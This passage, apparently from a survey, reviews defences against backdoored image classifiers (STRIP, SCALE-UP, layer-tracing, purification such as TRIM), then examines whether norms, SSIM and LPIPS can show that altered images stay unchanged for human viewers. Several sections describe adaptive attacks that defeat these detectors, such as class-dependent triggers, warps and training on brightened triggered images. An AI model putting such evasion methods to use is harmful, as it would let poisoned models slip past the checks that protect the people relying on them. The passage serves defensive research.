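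A warp consists only of small shifts in the image's edges and textures, and blending in a second, unwarped picture adds edges that have not shifted. Nguyen and Tran found that this breaks the warp, so WaNet's triggered images had about the same entropy as images in a clean model. Li and colleagues' attack, which hides a text string in noise fitted to each image, also produced higher entropy than the older attacks they compared it with, probably because blending disturbs the match between the noise and the picture.

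An attacker can also make the trigger depend on the image's class. Gao and colleagues trained a model in which the trigger worked 98.2% of the time on seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and much less often on two others. Blending in another picture can remove the class content that such a trigger needs. The entropies of triggered and clean images then overlapped, and Gao and colleagues concede that STRIP is not effective against this type of attack.

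They also tried an adaptive attack, in which the attacker blends poisoned images with clean ones, gives the blends random labels and adds them to the training set. This trains the model to make uncertain predictions on such blends. The attack success rate remained 99.95%, and entropy no longer distinguished triggered images from clean ones. But the entropy for blends of clean images also rose above 3, close to the maximum of about 3.3 for ten classes. A defender who knows the normal range of entropy would therefore suspect the model, even without being able to pick out the triggered images.

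### Multiplying the pixel values

Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, need only the predicted label. They multiply every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, cap the results at the maximum brightness, and count how often the label stays the same:

consistency = (number of the five copies with the original label) / 5

If the label of a cat image changes to "bird" or "frog" in four of its five brightened copies, the image's consistency is 0.2. A triggered image that keeps the target label in all five has a consistency of 1, and the defender flags it. Images from some classes keep their labels more often than others when brightened, so a defender with a few clean images per class can adjust the score for the predicted class.

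This works for much the same reason that attackers can use a bolder trigger at test time. Guo and colleagues also give a theorem, but it covers only a simplified model trained on nearly as many poisoned images as clean ones. Their experiments are better evidence, because the method still separated triggered images that fooled the model from clean ones well when only 0.4% of the training data was poisoned.

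Brightening an image can leave a warp in place because it does not superimpose a second picture. Guo and colleagues measure detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen triggered image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. Against WaNet's warping attack on CIFAR-10, SCALE-UP, which brightens images, scored 0.92, and STRIP, which superimposes them, scored 0.48. In a later test, SCALE-UP scored only 0.72.

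Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *TED++* that the cap on brightness causes a problem. A white sticker cannot get any brighter, but the area around it can, so a sticker on a pale background disappears once the background also reaches maximum brightness.

An attacker who knows about SCALE-UP can include brightened triggered images in the training data with their correct labels. This reduced the AUROC to 0.47, but it also made the backdoor so fragile that a little random noise in the incoming image often stopped it from working. A defender could combine SCALE-UP with added noise, though Guo and colleagues did not test an attacker who prepares for both.

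### Following an image through the layers

A defender who has the model file can examine the features computed at each layer as well as the final prediction. If a trigger makes the model classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, the image should resemble other stop signs in the early layers and speed-limit signs in the last ones. A real speed-limit sign should resemble its own class more consistently. At each layer, Le and colleagues rank a small set of clean images by how close their features are to those of the incoming image, and record the rank of the first one from the predicted class. They flag the image if the sequence of ranks is unusual for a clean image.

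The nearest clean image can be far away, so a triggered image can get a good position without resembling anything in the set. Le and colleagues estimate how far apart clean images normally are at each layer, and give any image further away than that the worst possible position. With five clean images per class on CIFAR-10, their method had an AUROC above 0.91 for all nine attacks, including two class-dependent ones that STRIP and SCALE-UP mostly missed.

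### Measuring how hard the answer is to change

The method for making adversarial examples can also be used to test an incoming image for a trigger. The defender repeatedly adjusts the image's pixels to raise the loss on the predicted label, and counts the steps until the label changes. In *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues found that triggered images usually took more steps than clean ones under six attacks, including BadNets, blending and WaNet.

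*Can We Mitigate Backdoor Attack Using Adversarial Detection Methods?* (2020) suggests a reason. An attacker making an adversarial example looks for the smallest change that moves one image across the boundary between two classes, so the image ends up just past it. A fixed trigger has to move every image across, so it moves many of them much further than necessary. Moving those images back across then takes more steps.

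Many triggered images also return to their correct class. Yin and colleagues observed this for at least 40% of them. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) reports roughly 20% to 50% for vision transformers, a newer type of network. Karayalçin and colleagues used the known trigger to find the direction in which it moves an image's features. In the later layers, the adversarial changes moved triggered images strongly the opposite way, which they interpret as undoing the backdoor. But the movement was about as strong in images that did not return to their correct class, so it may partly reflect leaving the target class, which any change of label would require.

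It is difficult to choose a number of steps above which to flag an image. Yin and colleagues note that the typical number differs between attacks, and that some triggered images change label after only a few steps. They avoid a fixed cut-off by ranking a whole training set and treating the images that take the most steps as poisoned. An incoming image arrives on its own, so the defender can rank it only against clean images they have kept. The test also uses the model's gradients, which a service that returns only labels does not provide.

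### Removing the trigger before classification

In purification, the defender alters every incoming image, so there is no need to decide which ones are suspicious. The alteration, such as blurring or compression, should damage a trigger but leave the subject recognisable. ShrinkPad shrinks the image and pads it back to its original size, which moves and distorts a trigger patch. ZIP blurs the image and then uses a diffusion model to regenerate the lost detail.

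Some triggers still work after the image has been altered. Nguyen and Tran displayed 50 warped images on a screen and photographed them with a phone, and the attack still worked on 96% of them. Attackers can train a backdoor to withstand particular changes, as Turner and colleagues did by repeating their pattern in all four corners. Stronger purification removes more triggers but also more of the detail that the classifier needs.

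TRIM, which Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) present in *Beyond Small Patches*, tries to limit this damage by replacing only suspicious parts of the image:

1. A segmentation model divides the image into regions, and the defender leaves out any that cover more than a quarter of it.
2. The defender fills in one region at a time to match its surroundings and asks the classifier for a new answer.
3. If the answer changes, the region is suspicious.
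4. The defender fills in all the suspicious regions of the original image together and uses the classifier's answer for the result.

The table gives averages over five attacks on CIFAR-10.

| Purification | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 97.9% |
| ShrinkPad | 73.3% | 8.8% |
| ZIP | 80.2% | 35.2% |
| TRIM | 85.8% | 3.8% |

TRIM performed best on both measures but still lowered clean accuracy by six points. One reason may be that small regions also affect how ordinary images are classified. Filling in the region containing the number on a speed-limit sign changes the classifier's prediction, so TRIM would treat the number as a trigger.

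Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used triggers of 3 × 3 pixels in these tests. They did not test a warp, which affects the whole image and leaves no small region to replace. In a separate test with input-aware triggers, which differ from image to image, the attack still succeeded 16.3% of the time. Filling in a region with a diffusion model takes about 5.9 seconds, which is too slow for a car's camera. For the CIFAR-10 images, they used a simpler method that takes 0.02 seconds.

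### Ten triggered images in a million

A detector that performs well in these tests can still be hard to use, because the tests typically contain about as many triggered images as clean ones. Suppose a service receives a million images, 10 of which carry a trigger. A detector that catches 95% of triggered images and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones would flag about 10,000 clean images and at most 10 triggered ones.

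| | Images | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With a trigger | 10 | 9 or 10 |
| Clean | 999,990 | about 10,000 |

Only about one flagged image in 1,050 carries a trigger. If a human reviewer spends ten seconds on each, the queue takes 28 hours.

The share of flagged images that carry a trigger depends on how common triggers are. If one image in a hundred carried a trigger, the same detector would flag 9,500 triggered images and 9,900 clean ones, so nearly half of the flagged images would be real attacks. If only 10 in a million did, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000 for the same share. Existing tests are too small to establish such a rate. Even if a detector raises no false alarms on 2,000 clean images, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 0.15%, or 1,500 per million.

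Running a second detector on the flagged images would help if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. With the same error rates, it would flag about 9 triggered images and 100 clean ones. STRIP and SCALE-UP would probably do worse as a pair, because both flag images whose label is hard to change, including some clean ones.

A reviewer who is asked whether someone has altered an image may miss a trigger that people rarely notice. It is safer to ask the reviewer what the image shows, without revealing the model's answer, and then compare the two answers. A warped stop sign still looks like a stop sign, so the reviewer will disagree with a model that answers "speed limit", even without noticing the warp. This check relies on label preservation, meaning that the trigger doesn't change what people think the image shows, and it works even if the trigger is completely imperceptible.

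The comparison also finds the model's ordinary mistakes. If the model is right about 93% of the flagged clean images, the reviewer will disagree with it on about 700 of them, as well as on the 9 or 10 triggered ones. Correcting all these labels stops the attacks that the detector flagged, but it doesn't show which errors were attacks. To find those, an investigator could check whether the model wrongly predicted one class unusually often, although 9 or 10 attacks might not stand out among 700 ordinary mistakes.

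When there is no time for review, the service could purify the flagged images automatically. If TRIM's six-point loss of accuracy held in either case, purifying all one million images would add about 60,000 wrong answers, while purifying only the 10,000 flagged images would add about 600.

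## What must an altered image satisfy to count as unchanged for people, and can a distance measure decide it?

Papers that describe a trigger as invisible claim more than that people would still give the altered image the same label. They often cite the distance between the altered image and the original as evidence, but whether it supports the claim of invisibility depends on who looks at the image and what they compare it with.

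### Same label, same appearance, no suspicion

An altered image can count as unchanged in three senses:

- **Label preservation.** People give it the same label as the original.
- **Indistinguishability.** People who see it next to the original cannot tell the two apart.
- **Lack of suspicion.** People who see it alone do not suspect that anyone has altered it.

Indistinguishability and lack of suspicion are both forms of imperceptibility. They differ in whether the viewer has the original.

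| Alteration | Same label | Indistinguishable | Unsuspicious alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow sticker on a stop sign | Yes | No | Only if a sticker doesn't look out of place |
| Reflection, as in Refool | Yes | No | Yes, if it looks like real glass |
| Every pixel value raised by 1 level out of 255 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Photograph of a cat swapped for one of a dog | No | No | Yes |

An indistinguishable image normally meets the other two standards as well, because people who can't tell it from the original will give it the same label and have no more reason to suspect it. But an image can keep its label and still arouse suspicion, or the reverse, as the sticker and the swapped photograph show.

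Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that whether people can tell an altered image from the original also depends on how long they look and how motivated they are to find a difference. People who miss a change at a one-second glance may find it after searching for a minute.

### What a realistic attacker needs

Gilmer and colleagues also asked which standard real attackers have to meet. They sorted attackers by what each is free to submit to a model, and looked for a convincing example of each type.

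| What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given image with changes nobody can detect | None found |
| A given image with any changes that keep its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks real | Disguising a face from a camera while guards watch |
| Anything with the required content | Spam and malware |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

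People who watch an illegal stream will put up with cropping or a strange border, so the attacker doesn't need to hide the changes. Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtlety can help, for example by making an attack easier to deny or letting it run longer before anyone notices. But an attacker who fails with an invisible change can usually try a visible one.

They apply the same reasoning to the stop sign, which is often used as an example in research on adversarial attacks. Someone who wants self-driving cars to crash could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes less skill than computing a subtle alteration. This argument is weaker for backdoors, because attaching a sticker also takes little skill and attracts less attention than knocking the sign down, but the sticker still does not have to be invisible.

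For the operator of a deployed model, label preservation matters most, because it lets a reviewer correct the model's answer. Lack of suspicion matters when someone is watching who could intervene, like the guards in the disguise example. Indistinguishability rarely matters, because the operator seldom has an original to compare the image with. For example, when the trigger is a sticker on a real sign, the camera never took a picture of the sign without the sticker.

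Label preservation helps a data curator spot a dirty-label attack, because the image still contradicts its wrong label. In a clean-label attack, the label is correct, so the curator has to notice the alteration itself, and lack of suspicion matters more. A curator who has the original can compare the two files by computer, which reveals even changes that no person could see. But resizing or re-saving a picture also changes its pixels, so a difference does not prove an attack.

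### Norms and PSNR

The simplest distance measures compare two images value by value. A 32 × 32 colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, so it is a list of n = 3,072 numbers. With each number on a scale from 0 to 1, let δᵢ be the change in the i-th number. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) lists three norms that researchers use to measure the size of the whole change:

- L0 = the number of values that changed
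- L2 = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)
- L∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

Some papers define L0 as the number of altered pixels rather than the number of altered values. A norm bound limits one of these norms to at most ε, and the images within that limit form a norm ball around the original.

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels, starts from the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average of the squared changes:

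MSE = L2² / n

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1 / MSE)

A higher PSNR means a smaller change. For images of a fixed size, PSNR is the L2 distance on another scale, so reporting both adds no information.

Suppose an attacker changes a 3 × 3 patch by 0.8 in all three colours. That is 27 values, so L2 is √(27 × 0.8²), or about 4.2. The MSE is 17.28 / 3,072, or about 0.0056, which gives a PSNR of 22.5 dB. The table compares this patch with altering every value by 8/255 and with moving an invented picture of a fence one pixel sideways. The fence has vertical bars four pixels wide, alternately at brightness 0.2 and 0.8, so the move changes one column in four by 0.6.

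| Change | L0 | L2 | L∞ | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 patch changed by 0.8 | 27 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 22.5 dB |
| Every value changed by 8/255 | 3,072 | 1.7 | 0.03 | 30.1 dB |
| Fence moved by one pixel | 768 | 16.6 | 0.6 | 10.5 dB |

The patch is the smallest change by L0 and the largest by L∞. Moving the fence is by far the largest change by L2 and PSNR, although most people would notice the patch first. Gilmer and colleagues similarly point out that shifting most images by one pixel is subtle to people but large by any of these norms.

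Real photographs give similar numbers. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, measured two 32 × 32 pictures, a dog and a horse, that other researchers had slightly shifted or rotated. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 values in each picture had changed, and the L2 distance from the original was at least 15.83. WaNet's warp also moves the image's content, so a norm can greatly overstate how visible the warp is.

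Norms can also understate a change, because they don't depend on where the altered pixels are. Changing nine pixels by 0.8 gives the same L0, L2 and L∞ distances whether the pixels form a small square in the sky or close the gaps in the "3" on a speed-limit sign, turning a limit of 30 into 80.

### SSIM and LPIPS

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares patterns instead of separate values. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, based it on the assumption that human vision is adapted to pick out the structure of a scene. It compares the two images in small windows. Let μ and μ′ be the average brightness of a window before and after the change, σ² and σ′² the variances, and c the covariance between the two versions. Then

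SSIM = (2μμ′ + C₁)(2c + C₂) / ((μ² + μ′² + C₁)(σ² + σ′² + C₂))

The constants C₁ and C₂, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 on this brightness scale, keep the result stable when the other terms are close to zero. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

An invented window with an average brightness of 0.5 shows the difference from PSNR. In every row, each value changes by 8/255, so PSNR is always 30.1 dB.

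| Change | Contrast of the window (σ) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| All values brighter | 0.1, like grass | 0.998 |
| Values randomly brighter or darker | 0.1, like grass | 0.96 |
| Values randomly brighter or darker | 0.01, like clear sky | 0.53 |

This fits the common experience that grain is easier to see in a clear sky than in grass. But SSIM is also sensitive to small movements. Sharif and colleagues report an SSIM of 0.36 for the slightly moved horse. In their examples, a picture with a different subject also scored higher than a noisy copy of the original. Two pictures of different animals scored 0.89, while a noisy copy of one of them scored 0.77 against its original. Swapping the face in a portrait for another person's gave 0.95, while adding noise to the portrait gave 0.87.

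LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, compares the features that a neural network computes for the two images. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. A simple version, which Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) use in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, has four steps:

1. Run both images through an image classifier and record the outputs of several layers.
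2. At each position in a layer, rescale the list of feature values to length 1.
3. Divide each layer's values by the square root of its number of positions, so that large layers do not dominate.
4. Join all the values into one long list φ(x) for each image and compute the straight-line distance between the lists, ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

A lower LPIPS means the images are more alike. Zhang and colleagues also offer a version that weights the features to fit human judgements.

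To test the idea, they collected 484,000 judgements. In each one, a person saw a small piece of a photograph and two distorted copies, and chose the copy closer to the original. The distortions included noise, blur, shifts and the output of image-processing networks. Features from trained networks matched people's choices much better than PSNR, SSIM or features from an untrained network did.

They used pieces of 64 × 64 pixels partly to keep people from judging by meaning. They note that a red circle could seem more like a red square or a blue circle, depending on what the viewer has in mind. So their results are evidence about visual similarity, and only indirectly about whether two pictures deserve the same label.

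### Why a distance cannot settle the label

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define what it would take for a distance to settle the label. A distance d is aligned with people's labels if, for every image x,

d(x, x₁) < d(x, x₂)

whenever x₁ has the same label as x and x₂ has a different one. Every picture of a cat must be closer to every other picture of a cat than to any picture of a dog.

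Norms such as L2 cannot decide whether an altered image counts as unchanged for people. Tramèr and colleagues took a photograph of a goldfinch and replaced the bird with a pineapple, which put the new image at an L2 distance of 19 from the original. They then added random noise with the same L2 to the original photograph, and the goldfinch remained easy to recognise. Any limit on L2 would therefore accept both images or reject both.

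This causes a problem for defences that train a model to keep its answer for every image within a norm bound. Suppose that turning the "30" sign into "80" has an L2 of 4.2, and that moving the sign sideways has an L2 of 10. Any bound large enough to cover the moved sign also covers the "80", so the training teaches the model to read "80" as "30". A bound below 4.2 avoids that error, but the model may still misread the moved sign because the training doesn't cover it.

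A better distance could avoid the problem for this sign, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a fully aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. The proof has two directions:

- **From distance to classifier.** Take one correctly labelled photograph of each kind of animal, and give every new photograph the label of the closest one. If the new photograph shows a cat, alignment guarantees that it is closer to the labelled cat than to any other labelled animal, so the answer is always right.
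- **From classifier to distance.** Set the distance between two images to 0 if the perfect classifier gives them the same label and to 1 if it does not. This distance is aligned.

A researcher who wants to use an aligned distance to find a classifier's mistakes would therefore need to have solved the classification problem already.

The result is limited because it concerns full alignment, which must hold for all pairs of images, including photographs of two cats in different poses and lighting. Checking small alterations requires only a limit within which no image changes its label. A low enough norm bound can provide that, though it excludes harmless changes such as a shift.

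The lemma also concerns only labels. The distance in the second half of the proof is 0 for any two pictures of cats, however different they look, so it could not show whether someone had altered a picture. The lemma does not rule out a distance that predicts when people will notice a difference.

Researchers need to choose a norm bound for their dataset and have people label images at that bound. The test images should include some that a person or an algorithm has deliberately altered to look more like another class. If Tramèr and colleagues had tried only random noise on the goldfinch image, an L2 distance of 19 would have looked safe.

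### Comparing the measures with people's answers

Sharif and colleagues ran this kind of test. They recruited 399 people in the United States through an online platform and showed each of them images from one of three groups:

- original images
- ordinary adversarial examples, made to fool a classifier
- images altered within about the same distance to mislead both the classifier and people

Each participant labelled 25 images by choosing from ten classes. No participant saw two versions of the same image, so they could not compare an altered image with its original.

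For the L0 test, a member of the research team manually edited handwritten digits, trying to change as few pixels as possible. For the L2 and L∞ tests, the researchers used an algorithm on CIFAR-10 photographs. It raised SSIM for the ordinary adversarial examples and lowered it for the images meant to mislead people. The table shows how often participants gave the correct label.

| Distance from the original | Originals | Ordinary adversarial examples | Made to mislead people too |
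|---|---|---|---|
| L0: 4% to 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2: 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞: 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

For the hand-edited digits, most participants chose the wrong label every time, and they were nearly as confident as those who saw the originals. The results show that keeping a change within a norm bound does not guarantee that people will still give the image its original label. Typical attacks within the same bound can still preserve labels well, because they are not designed to mislead people.

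Sharif and colleagues' L2 and L∞ limits were large, however. An L2 of 6 corresponds to a typical change of about 28 levels out of 255 in each value, and an L∞ of 0.1 allows changes of up to about 26. Turner and colleagues' limit for the label-consistent attack corresponds to an L2 of about 1.2 on the same scale. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that lower limits might make it impossible to mislead people, so their results provide little evidence about alterations that small.

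Correct labels also don't show whether people noticed the alteration. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this by showing participants an original photograph and an altered copy, in random order. Each picture appeared for one second, separated by a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and participants then said whether the two were the same or different. The researchers collected 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. Participants answered "different" 4.1% of the time when the two pictures were identical.

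They tested seven kinds of adversarial attack, each at three strengths. The table shows how often participants answered "different" for six of them. PPGD and LPA are attacks that Laidlaw and colleagues designed to stay within a limit on LPIPS.

| Attack | Small limit | Medium limit | Large limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ of 2, 4 or 8 levels out of 255 | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| Spatial distortion | 8% | 17% | 37% |
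| Recolouring | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| PPGD, with LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPA, with LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 | 14% | 27% | 45% |

An L∞ limit of 8 levels is common in research on adversarial examples, yet participants noticed a difference in 39% of cases at that limit. With changes of 2 levels, they reported a difference about as often as they did for identical pictures. They had one second for each picture and never saw the two together, so they might have noticed more with more time. But a viewer without the original would have nothing to compare, so the figures do not show how often an altered picture would arouse suspicion by itself.

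Like other tests on adversarial examples, this one is only indirect evidence about backdoors. Laidlaw and colleagues computed the alterations against classifiers trained to resist them, which may affect how the alterations look. The Narcissus trigger's limit of 16 levels in training is twice the largest L∞ limit in this test, so a claim that people cannot see the trigger needs separate evidence.

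LPIPS tracked people's answers closely. Laidlaw and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between the average LPIPS for the attacks and the share of "different" answers, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. They computed this LPIPS with AlexNet, an older image classifier, which matched people's answers better than the other networks they tried. Even LPIPS computed with an untrained network matched the answers better than L2 did.

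But these correlations are between averages. They show that LPIPS is good at ranking kinds of attack by visibility, not that it can predict whether people will notice the change in a particular image. A limit on LPIPS also does not determine how visible an attack will be. With the same limit of 0.5, participants noticed 9% of the PPGD alterations and 27% of the LPA ones, though this may be because PPGD used less of the permitted distance.

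### The case for norms

Despite these problems, norms are practical. A computer can calculate one almost instantly, and two research teams that apply the same norm to the same pair of images will always get the same number. Human studies cost money and take time, and their results depend on the participants and the viewing conditions. An algorithm that searches for an attack may also need to check thousands of candidate images, which would be impractical if a person had to judge each one.

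Gilmer and colleagues explain that the norm ball began as a way to label altered images. If researchers assume that small changes never alter the class, they can give every image in the ball the original's label and test a classifier on new images without asking anyone to label them.

Some norms suit this purpose better than others. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) looked for handwritten digits of different classes that were close together. A "3" and a "7" differed in only 63 of their 784 pixels, so by L0 they were closer than a digit and a copy of it with faint noise in every pixel. But at least one pixel differed by the maximum amount, so even a generous L∞ limit would separate them. Goodfellow notes that faint noise is an unfavourable case for L0, which can do better in others. The advantage of L∞ may also depend on the data, since Sharif and colleagues misled people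 about small colour photographs with changes of only 0.1 in L∞.

Norms also make proofs possible. If each value in a 32 × 32 colour image may change by up to 8 levels, it can usually take 17 settings, which gives 17³⁰⁷² possible images, a number with 3,780 digits. No experiment could test them all, but a proof can cover every image within a norm bound. Randomised smoothing uses a norm bound in this way to limit the effect of any trigger that is small compared with the added noise.

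A proof of this kind still relies on the assumption that small changes don't alter an image's correct label. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence for handwritten digits that guarantees, for 87% of test images, that no change of up to 0.4 per pixel can alter the model's answer. The guarantee is mathematically correct, but changes of that size can make people see a different digit, and the model's answer should then change too.

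Changes outside the norm ball can also defeat a model that performs well inside it. Gilmer and colleagues tested a digit classifier that had withstood many attacks with an L∞ limit of 0.3. They ignored the limit and altered only background pixels, leaving the digit readable, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. The changes were obvious but preserved the label, which is all that many real attackers need.

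For changes this large, researchers can ask people what the image shows. Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, altered generated pictures until a classifier gave a chosen wrong answer. In one case, darkening the sky over a volcano and adding an eruption changed the classifier's answer to "goldfish". Five people voted on what each picture showed, and the majority decided whether the original label still applied.

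Dunn and colleagues mention a fixed limit on the size of the change as a way to avoid human judges. For a picture of a volcano, a strict limit would exclude altered versions that still show a volcano, and a loose one would allow some that no longer do. The judges also voted on the unaltered pictures and, in a typical test, rejected about 53 of 192 because the generator had not produced a recognisable example of the intended class. Measuring the distance from the original could not have revealed this, because that method assumes the original's label is correct.

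## Do people still give altered images the right label?

The most direct way to test whether an altered image keeps its label is to ask people what it shows. Raters choose a label without seeing the original, and the researchers combine their votes using a stated rule. The raters also label unaltered images as a control, because people make mistakes on those too.

### From votes to a label

The result can depend on how the raters' votes are combined. In an invented example, ten raters look at four versions of a handwritten 3 that an attacker has altered to resemble a 5.

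| Votes | Label by majority | Label if 70% must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 9 for "3", 1 for "5" | 3 | 3 |
| 6 for "3", 4 for "5" | 3 | None |
| 4 for "3", 6 for "5" | 5 | None |
| 2 for "3", 8 for "5" | 5 | 5 |

The alteration changed the majority label in two of the four versions. Under the 70% rule, it changed the label in one version, and two versions have no agreed label.

A high score by majority vote also overstates how well a single reviewer would do, because the vote hides individual mistakes. If each rater is right 90% of the time and they err independently, the majority of three raters is right 97.2% of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1).

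An early test, from 2015, used handwritten digits. An algorithm set individual pixels to full brightness until a classifier gave a chosen wrong answer. On average, this meant changing about 4% of the pixels. The researchers recruited 349 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one. People gave the correct digit for 95.3% of the unaltered images, about 90% of those with up to 14.29% of their pixels altered, and 71% of those with more altered. Almost half of the 10% error rate on the moderately altered digits would have occurred without any attack, since people also mislabelled nearly 5% of the unaltered ones.

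Sharif and colleagues' hand-edited digits had a similar number of changes, but people labelled only 3% of them correctly, because the editor was trying to mislead people.

### Majority votes on generated images

Human labels are especially useful when an attack has no norm bound, since nothing else then limits how far the image can change. In *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019) altered pictures by adjusting the internal values of StyleGAN, an image generator. Its style values control features such as viewpoint, furniture and colour, and its noise values control fine detail. The researchers changed one set or the other in small steps until a classifier gave the wrong answer.

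The test used 2,400 noise-based pictures and 2,400 style-based ones, showing ten kinds of scene as well as cars and cats. Three Mechanical Turk workers labelled each picture, and the majority label matched the intended one for 99.7% of the noise-based pictures and 98.7% of the style-based ones. About 38 of the 4,800 pictures failed, some because the style changes had made them unrecognisable.

Poursaeed and colleagues do not report the same vote for unaltered generated pictures, so some of the 38 may be failures of the generator rather than effects of the alteration. A control could hardly change the conclusion, because 38 is so few. A control mattered much more in Dunn and colleagues' study, where judges rejected over a quarter of the unaltered pictures.

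People still gave the intended labels, so the classifier's different answers count as real errors. Poursaeed and colleagues also tested a classifier protected by randomised smoothing on 800 of the car and cat pictures. Its accuracy was 63.1% on clean images, 37.8% on the noise-based pictures and 21.7% on the style-based ones. The changes were too large for the smoothing guarantee to cover.

### Digits altered to change people's answers

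Tramèr and colleagues tested the opposite kind of attack, which tries to change what people see while staying within a norm bound. To turn an 8 into another digit, their algorithm searches the training set for digits of other classes, shifts and rotates them slightly, and picks the one closest to the 8. It then changes the 8 to look more like that digit. For the L0 version, it groups the pixels that differ between the two images into clusters and changes only some of the clusters. In one example, removing part of the 8 turned it into a 3. Successful L0 alterations changed an average of 25.9 of the 784 pixels.

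The researchers generated 100 altered digits for each limit. One of them also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the raters agreed on a label different from the original.

| Digits | Made by | Label changed |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | – | 0% |
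| L0 | Algorithm | 55% |
| L∞ of 0.3 | Algorithm | 21% |
| L∞ of 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| L∞ of 0.4 | Algorithm | 37% |
| L∞ of 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

All raters agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered control digits, and over 90% agreed on the other two, so careless answers cannot explain the changes.

The votes on altered digits are less precise than those on unaltered ones. Forty people gave about 2,000 answers on unaltered digits, or 20 per digit, but the other 2,000 were spread over several hundred altered digits, which is fewer than ten each on average. With seven votes, five for the same new label would meet the 70% rule and four would not. The L0 counts also contain a mistake. The paper lists 55 digits with a new label, 34 with the original one and 18 without agreement, which adds up to 107 when there were only 100 digits.

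These problems are too small to explain the jump from 26% to 88% for the hand-made digits. A likely reason is that the higher limit leaves little contrast. On a scale from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.3 can turn a black pixel into 0.3 and a white one into 0.7. A limit of 0.4 can turn them into 0.4 and 0.6, so an editor can almost erase one stroke and draw another that is just as strong. The algorithm did much worse than a person at the same limit, so its 37% understates how often such changes are possible.

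*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) had already reported the same 55% and 21%, also with 40 raters. The two papers share most of their researchers and seem to describe one experiment, so the later one is not an independent replication.

### A certified model that is wrong

The new labels expose a weakness in models trained to ignore small changes. Tramèr and colleagues took the certified model, whose guarantee covers changes of up to 0.4 per pixel on 87% of test digits, and ran it on all 100 digits that their algorithm had altered within that limit. The model gave the original label for 96% of them but agreed with the raters' labels for only 63%. On the hand-made digits, it agreed with the raters' labels for only 12%.

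The result follows almost directly from the human study. If people change their label for 37% of the digits and the model keeps nearly all the original labels, the two sets of labels can match on only about 63% of the digits.

An undefended model agreed with people on 33% of the digits whose labels had changed after alterations of up to 0.3, while a model trained to resist adversarial examples of that size agreed on none. Tramèr and colleagues also found that models trained against larger changes agreed with people less often. Adding shifted and rotated digits to the training data helped, but models trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended one.

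Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. This removes most small changes, so the classifier is very hard to fool with them. But the rounding also removes a faint stroke that turns a 1 into a 4 for a human reader, so the classifier receives the same image for both digits.

### Photographs within the usual limit

A limit of 0.4 is far above the 8 levels out of 255 (about 0.03) usually allowed for photographs such as those in CIFAR-10. Most researchers assume that changes within the smaller limit don't alter an image's correct label.

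Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues checked this assumption in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They trained a model that classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. This was a record in 2024. Three people and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, then labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the model got wrong and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people later labelled the clean versions of these images. Their accuracy was on average 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the clean ones.

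The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave it the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In about 280 of these (39%), the model and most of the raters gave the same wrong answer, so the attack had apparently produced a picture of something else. In the rest, no object was clearly visible.

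| | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid ones |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person (estimate) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

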